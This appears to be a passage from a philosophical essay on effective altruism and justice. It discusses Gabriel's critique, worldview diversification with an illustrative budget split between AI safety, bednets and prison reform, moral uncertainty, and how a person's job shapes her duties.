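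Her analogy fits a government's aid budget better than a private gift, because the people of Group X may have been entitled to the resources they lost. Still, the neglect she describes would be real even if we didn't call it harm.

Donors who acted on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would give almost everything to AI safety, because it saves about 40 trillion times as many lives per dollar as bednets. If its returns are logarithmic, spending on it would have to grow 40 trillion times before bednets became as good a buy. But if we count only people now alive and assume a 10% risk, saving a life costs $1,200 through AI safety and $3,000 through child health. AI safety would then stop being the better buy once its budget grew from $2 billion to $5 billion. Hupfer's objection is therefore serious if the case for AI safety relies on enormous future populations, but much weaker if it rests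 on the danger to people alive today.

### Making room for justice

Gabriel thinks effective altruism can meet much of the objection from justice, depending on which version of effective altruism people accept. In the "thin" version, people should use a substantial part of their spare resources to do as much good as they can, but may disagree about what is good. The "thick" version adds that good means welfare, that we should always maximise it, and that we should compare ways of doing so scientifically. Equality, rights and priority for the worst off then matter only through their effects on welfare.

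He suggests three changes:

- Effective altruists could let equality and priority for the worst off decide between options when their estimates are too uncertain to do so.
- They could check whether any of their recommendations seriously harm particular people or groups.
- They could offer different advice to donors with different values, and look for causes that do well on all of them.

The tie-breaker matters because estimates for AI can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If AI risk is 1%, the Rikers campaign is well within that margin, so a donor could choose it for reasons of justice without giving up the search for effective causes. If the risk is 10%, the campaign falls outside it. Gabriel gives two reasons to make room for such values. Effective altruists might have the wrong moral theory, and they risk putting off people who want to do good effectively but also care about fairness.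 *Effective altruism*, a reply to his paper, argues that several of his criticisms fail but concedes that others need much more study.

Sebo and Singer are right that effective altruists can assess political campaigns as well as charities. But Gabriel points out that movements such as abolitionism succeeded partly because their members stayed with one goal when success looked unlikely. People who change causes whenever the estimates change may give up too soon. A funder could reduce this danger by promising a campaign ten years of support, though it would miss better opportunities that appear in the meantime.

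Crary's objection to impartial totals remains, but Crisp and Pummer offer a way round it. They describe a minimal version of effective altruism that is compatible with rights, moral constraints and special duties, so a person can meet her strict duties first and then do the most good with what is left. Effective altruism can accommodate justice in that way, but then it no longer gives everybody the same priorities.

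### Dividing a budget between outlooks

People who can't settle these disputes may prefer to split their money. Gabriel describes a donor who must choose between two national HIV plans. One spends everything on condoms, which prevent more harm per dollar than drugs for people who already have the virus. The other puts 90% into condoms and 10% into the drugs. Most governments and affected populations have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel thinks this is partly because people value the hope of treatment if they fall ill.

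Worldview diversification, which Open Philanthropy practised with its "buckets", similarly splits a budget between whole moral outlooks. A donor with $10 million might have three outlooks. On the longtermist outlook, the best cause is AI safety. On one that counts only people now alive, it is bednets, assuming AI risk is 1%. On one concerned with repairing injustice, she would give half to prison reform and a quarter each to racial justice and climate change.

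| Weights (longtermist / people now alive / justice) | AI safety | Bednets | Prison reform | Racial justice | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | $6m | $2m | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | $2m | $6m | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | $2m | $2m | $3m | $1.5m | $1.5m |

If she comes to believe AI risk is 10%, AI safety beats bednets even when she counts only people now alive. The bednet money then moves to AI safety, which receives $8 million, $8 million and $4 million respectively. So changing her estimate of the risk can alter the split as much as changing her moral outlook.

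She could instead handle moral uncertainty by multiplying the value each outlook gives an option by her confidence in that outlook. But if she accepts that $100 spent on AI safety saves a trillion lives, then even with only 1% confidence in strong longtermism, she would count each $100 as saving ten billion lives. She would then give everything to AI safety, which separate budgets prevent.

The method has its own problems. She can't determine from evidence whether justice deserves 20% or 60%. The result also depends on how she divides the outlooks. If she treated racial justice and prison reform as two outlooks with equal shares instead of one, she could double their funding without changing her mind. Fixed shares can also make her miss opportunities. If a ballot campaign needs $3 million this year and the justice share is only $2 million, she should be able to borrow from the AI share and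 repay it later. A percentage is also the wrong way to handle a debt, because someone who owes a neighbour $200 should pay all of it, even if her justice budget is $100.

A small donor may have no reason to split her gift between AI safety and prison reform, because other donors already fund both and now give about five times as much to AI safety. If she thinks the ratio should be three to one, she should give everything to prison reform, and if ten to one, everything to AI safety. A foundation large enough to noticeably change that ratio has a much better reason to divide its money.

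### What a person is placed to do

Strict duties depend on what people have done and the power they hold, so a person's position affects both what she owes and how much good she can do. A prosecutor who stops asking for bail in 500 minor cases a year, each of which would have meant 20 days in jail, spares people about 27 years of jail annually. At Sempere's rate of 1.9 healthy years for each year behind bars, that saves about 52 healthy years. By the earlier figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety saves about 33 healthy years if AI risk is 1%. She can do both, because changing her bail requests takes none of the money she could donate.

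Her influence would matter less if judges set bail anyway, and she would have to consider any extra crime. But many people, like her, can use their job, vote and savings for different causes. A safety engineer at an AI company can refuse to approve a dangerous system and also vote for a reforming district attorney.

The hard choice is usually about a career, because an experienced prison campaigner who moves into AI policy leaves her knowledge and allies behind. Gabriel argues that effective altruists should value organisations devoted to a single cause and work with them where their goals overlap. The ranking of causes matters much more for a student with no campaigning experience, who may have time to try both kinds of work before committing to either.
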